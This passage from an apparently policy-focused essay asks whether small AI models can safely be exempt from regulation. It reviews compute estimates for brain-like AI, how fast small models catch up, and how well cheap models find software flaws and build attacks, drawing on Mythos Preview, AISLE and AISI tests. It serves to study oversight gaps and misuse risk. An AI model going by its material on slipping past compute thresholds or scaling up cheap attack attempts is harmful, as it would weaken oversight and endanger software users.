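Byrnes favours the low end at each step. He thinks that 10^14 is the better figure for synapses, that the average firing rate is closer to 0.1, and that one operation per signal is enough. He would then cut the result by perhaps another factor of 100, because programmers who understood the algorithm could write it directly for a computer chip instead of simulating nerve cells. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers far faster than it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying them. He admits he can't justify the exact factor.

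This leads Byrnes to treat 10^14 FLOP per second as a very conservative upper bound. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gaming PCs, performs about 8.3 × 10^13. He gives a 75 percent chance that one PC with this card could run a human-level system at human speed. Both the card and the odds date from January 2023, but the odds assume that people have had about three years to make the method efficient after it becomes widely known. At the top of Carlsmith's range, running such a system at human speed would take about 1,200 of these cards.

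Memory is a further problem. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores at most about 10 GB of information. After a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised thousands of books, he became more comfortable with a limit of 100 GB. An RTX 4090 has 24 GB of memory, so under the new limit the information might not fit on the card. Byrnes kept his odds the same, saying he had already allowed for such errors.

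Jacob Cannell, an engineer who has worked on neural networks and graphics chips, raised a stronger objection in the discussion below the essay. A graphics card reaches its top speed only on dense blocks of arithmetic, but most possible connections in the brain are absent. Cannell thinks that running a brain-sized network would require fetching about 10^14 bytes from memory every second, a hundred times what one RTX 4090 can fetch. Byrnes replied that GPT-3 seems to need about a tenth as many operations as the brain's language areas for the same amount of thinking, so the brain's large storage doesn't appear to save computation. Cannell answered that the brain learns language from perhaps a hundredth as much data.

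Nobody can settle this without the algorithm. For an exemption it makes little difference, because a start-up can buy a hundred gaming cards.

### Running, training and discovering

A system that is cheap to run could still be expensive to train. Byrnes compares the cost of training with the cost of one year's work. For a person, growing up for 20 years takes about 20 times as much brain computation as working for one. For AI systems like today's language models, he cites an estimate that the ratio might be several hundred million. If a new method resembled the brain in this respect and ran at 10^14 FLOP per second, 20 years of learning would take

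10^14 × (6.3 × 10^8 seconds) = 6.3 × 10^22 FLOP

or a tenth of what the 7-billion-parameter model took. In *Foom & Doom 1* Byrnes goes lower still and expects training to need a thousandth of the compute used for GPT-4, or about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Ten Nvidia H100 chips could do that in roughly three weeks, and even MIRI's draft agreement would let people own 16 of them unmonitored.

If the ratio turned out to be hundreds of millions, only a few organisations could train such a system from scratch, and regulators could watch them. Byrnes doubts that this would help for long, because someone would eventually leak or steal the weights, and many people could then afford to fine-tune them. But regulators could still use a compute threshold to identify the first system, which they can't do if training takes little compute.

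These figures leave out the compute needed to discover the method. A thousand full-sized attempts at 2 × 10^22 FLOP each would total 2 × 10^25, twice the EU's threshold for systemic risk, but the threshold applies to each model separately. Researchers could also do much of the work on far smaller test systems. Byrnes thinks progress depends mainly on people who experiment with toy models and publish their results. In 2025 he guessed that the method was 5 to 25 years away, but stressed that nobody knows.

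### Would a small group get there first?

People have argued for years about whether AI could improve this suddenly. In a 2021 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano said he expected weaker systems to transform the economy first. Yudkowsky replied that the prototypes the Wright brothers built before their Flyer weren't just slower versions of it.

Byrnes concedes that people rarely stumble on a hugely profitable technology that they could have had years earlier. His counterexamples include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. The suitcase is a poor comparison, since no one was spending billions of dollars to improve luggage. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematics problem that no one had proved despite a million-dollar prize, and argues that a proof can be hard to find and still look simple afterwards.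 That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a simple algorithm would already have been found, but it doesn't show that the discoverer would probably be a small group.

In the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that the first versions would be inefficient. They might need 1,000 times the compute of a human lifetime to match top experts, while already beating people at certain tasks. Their developers would then need time to improve them and might have to wait for more chips. He estimated that even in Go, raising a program from skilled human play to strongly superhuman play takes 30 to 300 times more compute. Another commenter added that evolution builds by small steps, so the brain must contain many inventions that were each useful on their own. If there were 20 of them, a system with only some could be valuable, and the rest could take years to find.

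Byrnes accepts that early versions will work badly, but he thinks they will impress no one until nearly all the essential parts are in place. Another participant in the discussion compared this to copying a steam engine one piece at a time, where the copy might not run until the last piece goes in. Byrnes also points out that people run far more experiments on small computers than on the largest clusters. A university group that found a better method might bring it to human level on its own machines before anyone thought of scaling it up.

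Greenblatt gave about a 3 percent chance that a team with fewer than 32 H100s would go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group had built powerful AI. This event is narrower than the one Byrnes predicts, which could take up to two years. Greenblatt also saw the enormous investment in AI as modest evidence for gradual progress, because people who expected a sudden jump had not predicted that investment.

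Cannell doubts there is room for such a large gain in efficiency. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, he argues that evolution explored designs for intelligence for hundreds of millions of years and repeatedly arrived at similar solutions, which AI researchers have now largely rediscovered. He also argues that the brain is already close to the point where improving one property, such as speed, worsens another, such as energy efficiency. He therefore thinks a sudden software improvement of many orders of magnitude is unlikely, and that it becomes less likely with each year of smooth progress.

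Cannell was answering Yudkowsky, who thought a machine could be vastly more efficient than the brain. Byrnes's argument requires only a machine that learns about as efficiently as the brain, so the brain's efficiency doesn't count against it. Cannell and Byrnes disagree about whether AI researchers have already found the brain's main tricks. Cannell also estimates that training a human-level system would take 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP, and the lower part of that range is below every compute threshold now in law.

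The table compares these estimates with the laws' compute thresholds. The second row uses a rough figure for the compute of a human lifetime, taken from the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*. The last row multiplies that figure by Greenblatt's factor of 1,000.

| Estimate for a human-level system | Training compute (FLOP) | EU systemic-risk line (10^25) | California and New York line (10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|
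| Byrnes's guess | 2 × 10^22 | 500 times below | 5,000 times below |
| One human lifetime | 3 × 10^23 | 33 times below | 330 times below |
| Cannell's range | 10^24 to 10^26 | 10 times below to 10 times above | 100 times below to level |
| Inefficient first version | 3 × 10^26 | 30 times above | 3 times above |

Whether a compute threshold would give any warning therefore depends heavily on how inefficient the first version is. If Greenblatt is right, the first human-level system of the new kind would cross both thresholds, and regulators would hear of it before anyone built versions that need less compute.

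Byrnes has not changed his mind since 2025. After looking into how language models had become more efficient, he said in the comments that he stood by the post. In the 2026 interview the host, Liron Shapira, compared language models to aeroplanes and the next kind of AI to rockets. Byrnes agreed, and added that inventing a heat tile for a rocket doesn't improve aeroplanes. He worries about research that people dismiss because it doesn't improve language models. This would explain why a dangerous line of work looked unimportant, but it also makes his theory hard to check, since he would expect no visible progress whether the theory was right or wrong.

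### What oversight would have to reach

If Byrnes is right, the dangerous training run would fall far below any compute threshold, and a revenue test would probably exempt the group behind it. Tests before release might come too late, because he expects superintelligence to arrive while the developers are still experimenting and have released nothing. He doesn't rule out a single training run that goes from irrelevant to superhuman within a week. Tests during training would be more useful, but he expects such a system to keep learning, so it could fail a test of a dangerous skill and acquire the skill soon afterwards. The expiry date from the previous section wouldn't help either, because it depends on steady progress from abilities that large models have already shown.

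The remaining option is to control research. Byrnes thinks that once the method became public, tens of thousands of groups and individuals around the world could train such a system. To prevent this, governments would have to stop people from finding or publishing the method, which would mean supervising papers, code and small experiments. Waiting until it was public would be worse, because governments would then have to control ordinary computers. When Byrnes wrote his hardware essay, people had already bought about 130,000 RTX 4090 graphics cards, apparently mostly for gaming PCs. He thought only extraordinary measures, "like totalitarian-level surveillance", could keep the technology under control.

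Byrnes doesn't recommend any of this. He thinks toy-model research is so unlikely to be regulated that discussing it is a waste of time. He recalls that the United States once restricted the export of an algorithm, but the algorithm spread anyway and the restrictions turned out to be unconstitutional. He would rather prepare for the new systems now by working out how to give them safe motives and how to test them in isolation.

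The practical objection to supervising research is that nobody would know what to look for. Byrnes expects the dangerous work to look like a minor academic topic until shortly before the catastrophe. Inspectors would have to restrict large parts of machine learning, and perhaps of neuroscience, without any dangerous result to justify it. A 3 percent chance of extinction would justify drastic precautions, but only if they had a reasonable prospect of working. Strict limits on compute could backfire by pushing laboratories to look harder for efficient methods.

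Ending the exemption for small language models would be a poor response to this risk. Testing a 7-billion-parameter chatbot can't reveal an algorithm that another group has yet to discover, and the cost would fall on developers whose models Byrnes isn't worried about. A narrower rule could require developers of any size to report a training method that produces a large model's abilities with, say, a hundredth of the compute. The rule would be a very small burden on honest developers. It would help if early versions of the new system work badly for a year or two, as Greenblatt expects, but would probably fail if the whole change takes a week.

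## How fast small models catch up with large ones

Barring the sudden breakthrough that Byrnes fears, small models would become dangerous by catching up with large ones, so an exemption is safe only until they do. At the rates used for illustration earlier, with 3 to 16 times less compute needed each year, that would take from under two years to nearly five for the 7-billion-parameter model. Researchers have tried to narrow the range by measuring how small a model can be and still reach a given score, how many months small or open models trail the best ones, and how much training compute a given ability takes.

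### Smaller models with the same scores

Puri collected scores for more than 5,000 open-weight models from a public leaderboard on Hugging Face. He averaged each model's scores on six tests, including mathematics, graduate-level science and following instructions. For each date, he took all the models that had passed a given average and found the size that separated the smallest quarter from the rest. For an average of 35 percent, that size fell about tenfold in a year.

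The highest average score on the leaderboard was 52 percent, so the trend mostly describes weak models getting smaller. The data is also old. Puri's paper is dated January 2026, but Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, notes that the leaderboard closed in February 2025, so the year of rapid shrinkage he describes had ended by the time it closed.

His statistic can also fall without any improvement in small models. If hobbyists upload hundreds of fine-tuned copies of an 8-billion-parameter model that barely passes the mark, the smallest quarter will soon consist largely of those copies. And a tenfold fall in parameters doesn't mean a tenfold fall in training compute, because developers get more out of small models partly by training them on more text. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, training text per active parameter in open-weight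 models has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022.

### Models that fit on one graphics card

In August 2025 Epoch AI compared the best open models that fit on a single gaming card with the best models of any kind. It assumed weights were stored at 4 bits and set the limit at 28 billion parameters for Nvidia's RTX 4090 and 40 billion for the newer RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500. It fitted a trend line to the top scores in each group and measured how many months apart the lines were.

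Epoch puts the lag at 6 to 12 months. It was about 6 months on a composite index, a little over 7 on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, and 12 on LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

Small models caught up partly because the larger card raised the limit from 28 to 40 billion parameters during the comparison. Epoch also assumed short conversations of about 8,000 tokens. A model that reasons at length may produce 20,000 tokens, and the extra working memory would cut the RTX 5090's limit to roughly 25 billion parameters by Epoch's formula, below the 32 billion of several of the best models in the comparison. However, a user who accepts slow answers can run somewhat larger models than Epoch allowed.

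Epoch's data also allows a comparison of models of roughly the same size. The table shows models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and a frontier model for reference. GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, and guessing gets about 25 percent of them right. MMLU-Pro covers a wider range of subjects.

| Model | Parameters | Date | GPQA Diamond (%) | MMLU-Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
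| Mistral 7B | 7.2 billion | October 2023 | 18 | 25 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.0 billion | April 2024 | 30 | 41 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen3 8B | 8.2 billion | May 2025 | 61 | 74 |
| Xiaomi MiMo RL | 7.8 billion | June 2025 | 61 | 59 |
| Tencent Hunyuan 7B | 7.5 billion | August 2025 | 60 | 58 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Undisclosed | October 2024 | 60 | 77 |

Models of this size doubled their scores on GPQA Diamond in about a year, but progress was uneven across tests. OpenAI's o1-mini had reached 60 percent on GPQA Diamond in September 2024, 11 months before Hunyuan 7B did. On MMLU-Pro, Hunyuan 7B still scored 12 points lower than Claude 3 Opus had 17 months earlier. Regulators therefore can't assume that small models will lag by the same amount on a dangerous ability as they do on either test.

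Epoch's list shows no repeat of the gaming-card comparison up to late October 2026. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, allows a rough check. In a table from May 2026, Epoch AI gives 144.9 to an Alibaba model from February with 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored 147.3, so the smaller model was at least ten months behind. The Alibaba model's score is very uncertain, with a plausible range of 141 to 151, and is for the version that Alibaba runs on its own service. Still, the comparison gives no sign that the lag has shrunk much since 2025.

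### Open models and small models

The shorter lags reported in the news are for open-weight models of any size. Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026 the best open model was on average four months behind the frontier. It counted an open model as level with an older frontier model unless the older one was significantly better. When it required the open model to score higher, the lag grew to six months. An earlier Epoch analysis found an average lag of three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

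The lag in cyberattack skills is similar. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that GLM-5.2, an open model released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well on short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On longer exercises, it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. That is a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for earlier open models. In October Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, was 6 to 7 months behind.

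The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.2 and found it significantly less capable in cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. This is consistent with AISI's finding, because two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made unusually large gains in April. The lag measures how long ago closed models reached the ability that an open model has just matched. Open models could take more or less time than that to match Mythos Preview.

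Many of these open models are far too big to run on a gaming card. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion parameters, which take up about 118 GB at 4 bits and would need the memory of four RTX 5090s. Yet some of these models are small by training compute, the measure that laws use. Epoch estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, a little over half the EU's threshold. In January 2026 it scored 148 on Epoch's index, close to the 150 of OpenAI's GPT-5 from the previous August. Epoch estimates that GPT-5 took about 11 times as much compute to train as Kimi K2.5, though it labels its GPT-5 figure speculative.

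The lag that matters for an exemption therefore depends on how the exemption defines size. If a law exempts models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, the lag may be only about half a year, because some of the best open models fall below that threshold. If it exempts models that run on a home computer, the lag is closer to a year.

### Why public tests flatter small models

Most of these lags were measured on public benchmarks, whose questions anyone can download. Developers may train a model on those questions, or on many similar ones, so that its score overstates its general ability. Epoch AI warns that small open models are more likely than others to be tuned for specific benchmarks, so their real-world lag may be longer than measured.

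A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks measured how long open models took to pass a given score after a closed model first passed it. The best open models were about 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private ones.

Tuning may not explain the whole difference. All three tests classed as reasoning are among the private benchmarks, and those tests may be harder for open models. Testers also tend to run open models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score.

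The analysis covered open models of all sizes. If small models had the same problem, Epoch's estimate of 6 to 12 months would become roughly one to two years. This is a guess, but the uneven scores of the 7-billion-parameter models also suggest a longer lag.

A longer lag on private tests is only partly reassuring about misuse, because an attacker could tune a small model to one harmful task much as a developer tunes a model to a test. If training on similar questions can raise a small model's score on science questions, similar training might also raise its skill at a narrow dangerous task, if good training examples exist. A private test of general ability would miss that skill.

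### Estimates of algorithmic efficiency

A lag in months doesn't show how much training compute the later model used. In 2024, Ho and colleagues used data on hundreds of language models to estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance fell by a factor of about 2.8 each year. In December 2025 Epoch put the figure at about 6, with a range of 1 to 50, and MIRI put it at 16 to 60. MIRI's figure applies to developers reproducing an ability that someone else has already shown. They can copy published methods and train on outputs from the leader's models, as many developers of small models do.

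Anson Ho, who led the 2024 work, reviewed the evidence in a newsletter for Epoch AI. The estimates he collected had uncertainty ranges spanning 1.1 to 300 times a year. His own guess was 10 times a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure was between 2 and 50, though he said his guess might change from day to day.

The estimates vary so much partly because there is little data. One method picks a score, finds models that reached it with less and less training compute, and draws a line through them. Often only a handful of models qualify, and one such line implied an absurd 30,000-fold improvement each year. Other methods fit a statistical model to all the data at once, which requires strong assumptions. Ho's 2024 statistical model assumed that every developer had equally good methods at any given date, which he now calls clearly false. Another researcher, Parker Whitfill, argued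 that correcting this could make the estimated rate of progress much lower or much higher.

A single pair of models is easier to understand. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, roughly twice the EU's threshold. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released 29 months later, took about 5.5 × 10^23, slightly less than the 7-billion-parameter model from earlier sections. In Epoch's data gpt-oss-20b scores 62 percent on GPQA Diamond and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 31. The newer model did better with 38 times less compute, which implies a yearly factor of at least

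38^(12/29) ≈ 4.5

on that test. The figure leaves out any compute that went into larger models that helped produce the training data. It also comes from a public test that rewards long reasoning, which GPT-4 wasn't trained to do. Even so, a compute threshold would have covered the weaker model and exempted the stronger one.

### Gains that appear only at scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) pose the most serious challenge to these estimates in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained their own models and measured what each improvement contributed, rather than comparing published models.

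In one set of experiments, called ablations, researchers replaced newer features of a small modern transformer with older alternatives and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same prediction error. They changed how the model represents word order, how it keeps its internal numbers in a stable range, and how training adjusts its parameters. Most changes made a difference of less than a factor of two. All the improvements combined, including the switch to the transformer from the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate reductions gives a factor of 21.7, so the improvements overlap.

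Adding generous estimates from other studies for better data, mixture-of-experts designs and better tokenization brought the total gain to about 76-fold. By contrast, Ho and colleagues had estimated a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

Most of the missing gain, they argue, comes from improvements that save more compute the more a developer uses. Suppose that prediction error falls in proportion to C^(−a) with an old method and C^(−b) with a new one, where C is training compute and b is larger than a. The factor by which the new method reduces the compute needed is then proportional to

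C^(1 − a/b)

If a were 0.08 and b were 0.10, this factor would be 16 times larger at a million times the compute. Gundlach and colleagues found this pattern when they trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly high error and 29 times less to reach a lower one. Undoing the transformer's newer features hardly changed the slope.

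They then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023. At that scale, the switch to the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 352. A 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between parameters and training text cut it by another factor of 3.7, and all other improvements together by 2.6. The combined reduction is roughly 3,400-fold, much closer to the earlier estimate. At 10^16 FLOP, however, they put the gain over about a decade at perhaps 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware. They conclude that large developers have gained far more from better algorithms than small ones have.

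That conclusion doesn't apply directly to the models that laws exempt, because the slow progress was in experiments tens of millions of times smaller than the training run of the 7-billion-parameter model. That run used nearly 50 times the compute of the paper's typical 2023 model, and at that scale a developer gets the transformer's full benefit.

The result still matters for the exemption because small models can't gain from the switch to the transformer a second time. The other improvements up to 2023 cut the compute needed by about tenfold (3.7 × 2.6). Even if all of that reduction came after 2017, it averages only about 1.5-fold a year. At that rate, an ability that needs 10^26 FLOP today would take more than 12 years to come within the 7-billion-parameter model's compute budget.

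That calculation is probably too optimistic. Gundlach and colleagues didn't test better data, reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts) or anything introduced after 2023. Ho points out that they extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude, and the pattern might not hold that far. Even if past progress came mainly from one major advance, another could restart it.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses figures from an earlier version of the paper to work out what the finding means for policy. If developers had been limited to 10^18 FLOP, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7, and nearly all of that gain would still have come from the transformer. Forethought suspects the effect is larger than the paper claims. Gundlach and colleagues credit mixture-of-experts models with a twofold reduction in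 compute at any scale, but two other studies found 7-fold and 20-fold reductions that grew with compute. Reinforcement learning may also need large models, because training can only reward a model that sometimes succeeds.

Forethought concludes that a cap on training compute would stay effective for longer than people had assumed. This weakens the case for the ban on algorithm research in MIRI's draft agreement, which is based on the assumption that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls to a third each year. But if developers keep using more compute, improvements that depend on scale become easier to notice, and a ban on algorithm research would be harder to sustain.

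### Better data and larger teachers

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes attributes the large improvement in small models mainly to distillation from ever better large models. He estimates that changes to the core learning method since 2018, apart from the transformer itself, have improved compute efficiency by less than a factor of 10, or about 30 percent a year.

Byrnes checks his account against nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 and costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. He suggests that this 600-fold saving could come from multiplying four factors: 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning methods, 2.5 for more efficient use of chips and 8 for better training text. The split is a guess, and Byrnes says he is no expert on training language models. He also has an interest in the answer, because his theory of a sudden jump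 assumes that researchers quickly get close to the best efficiency a method allows.

A controlled experiment lends some support to his emphasis on data. In *pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han took one published model design and one public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on different combinations of the two. At 10^19 FLOP, the newest text cut the training compute needed by a factor of 12 compared with the oldest, while the newest design cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together they cut it by a factor of about 15, which is less than the product of the two separate factors. Over six years, a factor of 15 is equivalent to 1.57 per year.

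This is much slower than most other estimates, but the models were tiny, the tests were fairly easy, and the experiment left out synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Patel and Han also suspect that careful selection of training text matters most for small models, because they have little room to store anything useless. If so, this improvement favours small models, unlike those that Gundlach and colleagues identified.

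Synthetic text may matter even more. Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that developers have made most of their gains by replacing raw web pages with processed and machine-written text that targets the skills they want. Ho cites DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, which kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with about 3 percent of the training compute. That comparison excludes the compute used to train the teacher, and DistilBERT is a much simpler kind of language model than today's chatbots. But it shows how a small model can improve much faster than algorithms alone would allow. Distillation may also get around the difficulty of reinforcement learning on small models, because a small model can copy the reasoning that a large one learned that way.

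The low and high estimates therefore conflict less than they seem to. Better algorithms alone may give a factor of about 1.5 a year at fixed compute, while the comparison between GPT-4 and gpt-oss-20b implies at least 4.5. Better data, distillation, longer reasoning and tuning to tests could plausibly account for the difference. The higher rate is the appropriate one for deciding exemptions, because an attacker can use a small model's capabilities regardless of how it gained them.

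If small models improve mainly by learning from larger ones, a cap on the largest models would also slow the small ones, once developers had finished copying existing abilities. Without a cap, small models could keep following about a year behind, even if nobody found a better algorithm. A company might lengthen the lag by stopping outsiders from collecting its model's outputs, but it couldn't do this if the model's weights were public.

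### The measurement that would settle more

None of these trends tracks a dangerous ability in models of a fixed size. Puri and Epoch measured general skills, mostly with public tests, while AISI and CAISI tested cyber skills in the strongest open models. The next section describes tests of how well small models find software flaws, but there are too few to establish a trend.

A better study would choose a few size limits in advance, such as 8 billion parameters, one gaming card and 10^24 FLOP. Evaluators would find the strongest models within each limit from every half-year. They would fine-tune each model for a dangerous skill, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, using the same budget each time, and then give all the models the same private test of that skill. They would also run the test on frontier models to measure the lag directly.

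Evaluators could do much of this now, because the weights of Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and their successors are still available. They could reconstruct the trend since 2023 by testing these older models. Closed models that companies have withdrawn would be harder to test, though earlier private test results could fill some of the gaps.

If the scores of 8-billion-parameter models in a field stayed flat while frontier scores rose, exempting small models might be safe for years in that field. If their scores trailed the frontier by a steady 12 months, lawmakers would have about a year's warning of what small models will be able to do. The trend could easily differ between fields, because a small model may learn to write working attack code long before it can store enough biology to guide someone through a laboratory procedure.

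## What small models can do in cyberattacks, fraud and self-copying

Computer crime could be one of the first areas where small models become dangerous, because an attacker can run a program and see at once whether it works. Researchers have tested how well these models find flaws in software and estimated how much computing power a fraud campaign would need. The evidence is strongest for recognising a flaw, which is only the first step of an attack, and gets weaker with each later step.

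### Recognising a flaw in selected code

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that had found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software. Anthropic gave access only to selected partners so that they could repair important programs first. Within two days AISLE, a company that sells AI vulnerability discovery, replied that much cheaper models could do a lot of the same work. Its founder, Stanislav Fort, described the test behind this claim in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*.

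Mythos Preview had found a serious 17-year-old flaw in one function, a short self-contained piece of a program, in the operating system FreeBSD. Fort gave that function to eight models and told them how the rest of the system used it and which data came from outside. Each model answered once, without tools, and all eight spotted the flaw. The smallest model whose size is known, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, has 3.6 billion active parameters and costs $0.11 per million tokens. Its training compute was about one-eighteenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

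A model that called every function flawed would also have scored eight out of eight. Two days after the announcement, a reader pointed out that gpt-oss-20b still reported a flaw when he gave it the repaired function. Fort then ran six of the models three times on each version. They found the real flaw every time, but recognised the repaired code as safe in only 6 of 18 runs.

Fort also tested the models on a subtler flaw from OpenBSD, another operating system, and gave them a hint about the kind of arithmetic to consider. Only gpt-oss-120b worked out the whole problem. The table shows five of the models, with his grades for their OpenBSD answers.

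| Model | Parameters (active) | FreeBSD flaw | Repaired FreeBSD code judged safe | OpenBSD grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 20 billion (3.6 billion) | Found | 0 of 3 runs | C |
| gpt-oss-120b | 120 billion (5.1 billion) | Found | 3 of 3 runs | A+ |
| Qwen3 32B | 32 billion (all) | Found | 2 of 3 runs | F |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion (all) | Found | 0 of 1 run | B+ |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion (37 billion) | Found | 0 of 3 runs | B− |

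The test also included DeepSeek R1, which is far too large for a home computer. Model size was a poor predictor of the results. On a piece of harmless code that resembles a well-known kind of flaw, gpt-oss-20b gave the right answer while gpt-oss-120b and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got it wrong. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos* similarly reports that, for one class of flaw, an open model that users can run themselves found more of the real flaws than Mythos did, with a smaller share of false alarms, for $4.29 a run. The comparison is rough because Semgrep scored Mythos by a different method. Still, a regulator can't assume that the larger of two models is better at a narrow security task.

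### Searching for the flaw

The main criticism of AISLE's test is that Fort had already done much of the work of finding the flaws by choosing the function and supplying the context. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested how much that helped. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, gave five models the whole files that contained the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws and simply asked them to find the vulnerability. Each model had eight attempts at each file. None fully identified either flaw, although GPT-5.4 came close on FreeBSD twice. When Semgrep supplied only the relevant FreeBSD function, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the flaw every time.

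Small models would probably fail on whole files too, since Semgrep's five models were all larger or more capable than gpt-oss-20b. But the result depends heavily on the software around the model. Another security company, Vidoc Security, reported in *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* that GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did find the FreeBSD flaw. According to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, Vidoc had connected the models to a coding agent, a program that lets a model work through a task in many steps. Opus 4.6 also found the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 missed it every time.

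Fort answered the criticism in a follow-up, *System Over Model*, with a simple scanning program. For each file, the program has a model describe which parts handle outside data, look for flaws, and then check each reported flaw several times. Fort gave it the whole 1,653-line file that contained the FreeBSD flaw. With gpt-oss-20b, the program found the flaw in two of three runs and correctly passed the repaired file in all three. The same model had failed on the repaired function every time in the first test, so the better procedure removed some of its errors. Fort still expects the program to miss most of the harder flaws that AISLE's own system has found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

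Fort then ran the program on the entire core of FreeBSD, about 35,000 files, without telling it where to look. He used GPT-5.4 nano, OpenAI's cheapest model, whose size OpenAI doesn't publish. The scan left hundreds of reports, and he examined the 30 to 40 most promising ones with the help of coding assistants. Several described real defects. One was a memory error about 26 years old, whose severity FreeBSD's security team was still assessing when he wrote. All his experiments that weekend cost under $100.

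This is the best evidence that a cheap model can search a large program, but people and stronger software did the final sorting. The small open models only had to examine single files.

In *System Over Model, Tested*, the pseudonymous security researcher clearbluejar gave small models a harder task. Clearbluejar, who sells a course on this kind of work, ran Fort's program on about 50 FreeBSD files with gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 4 31B, each of which fits on one consumer graphics card. At first, neither model's final list included the famous flaw. Clearbluejar read all 30 reports on Gemma's list and found one real defect, which was unrelated to that flaw.

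Results were better in further runs on the file that clearbluejar already knew contained the famous flaw. Gemma found the flaw in all 17 new scans, and gpt-oss-20b confirmed it in 11 of 14 repeated checks. But someone looking for an unknown flaw would have to repeat the search on every file, and would get more false reports each time.

In an extra stage, the same model checked whether an attacker could reach each reported flaw, which cut Gemma's list from 30 to 5. When clearbluejar gave the model a correct report of the famous flaw at this stage, the model kept it in all five runs. The whole project cost about $12.

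### From a flaw to a working attack

Mythos Preview also relied on a search program and many runs. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic gave the model a one-paragraph request to find a vulnerability, had it rank a project's files by how likely they seemed to contain one, and started separate copies on different files. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000. Unlike the models in Fort's tests, Mythos Preview could run the software to test possible vulnerabilities.

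The difference was larger in the next step, writing a program that uses the flaw. Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released only in February, turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic engineers without security training also asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete, working attack by morning. A model can therefore be good at finding flaws long before it is useful for exploiting them.

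Fort asked his models how someone might attack FreeBSD, after telling them about its defences. He found their answers plausible but never ran them, and he says his tests don't show an open model carrying out an attack from start to finish. In OpenAI's tests, described earlier, retrained versions of gpt-oss performed worse in cybersecurity than a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" level.

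A real intrusion requires many such steps in a row. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models on a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where an attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview finished all 32 steps without help in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 on average. Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed to complete a second simulated network, modelled on industrial equipment, but a newer version of the model later completed both.

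AISI has published no results for small open models on these networks. Even Mythos Preview's success doesn't show that it could defeat a well-protected organisation, because the network had no defenders and nothing happened when the model did something that would normally set off an alarm. The simulation also shows little about catastrophe, because it only involved taking over one company's computers. An attack that killed many people would probably have to keep power, water or hospitals out of action for a long time, despite efforts to restore them.

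### Whether many cheap runs make up for weakness

Small models cost so little that an attacker could let them fail many times. At $0.11 per million tokens, $1,000 buys about 9 billion tokens. AISI allowed 100 million tokens for each attempt at its network, so the same money would pay for about 90 attempts with gpt-oss-20b. (The price is for text the model writes. Text it reads costs only $0.03 per million tokens, so the true number would be higher.)

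If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

For a task with 32 steps, each of which succeeds with probability q, p is q^32. The table applies this to 90 attempts.

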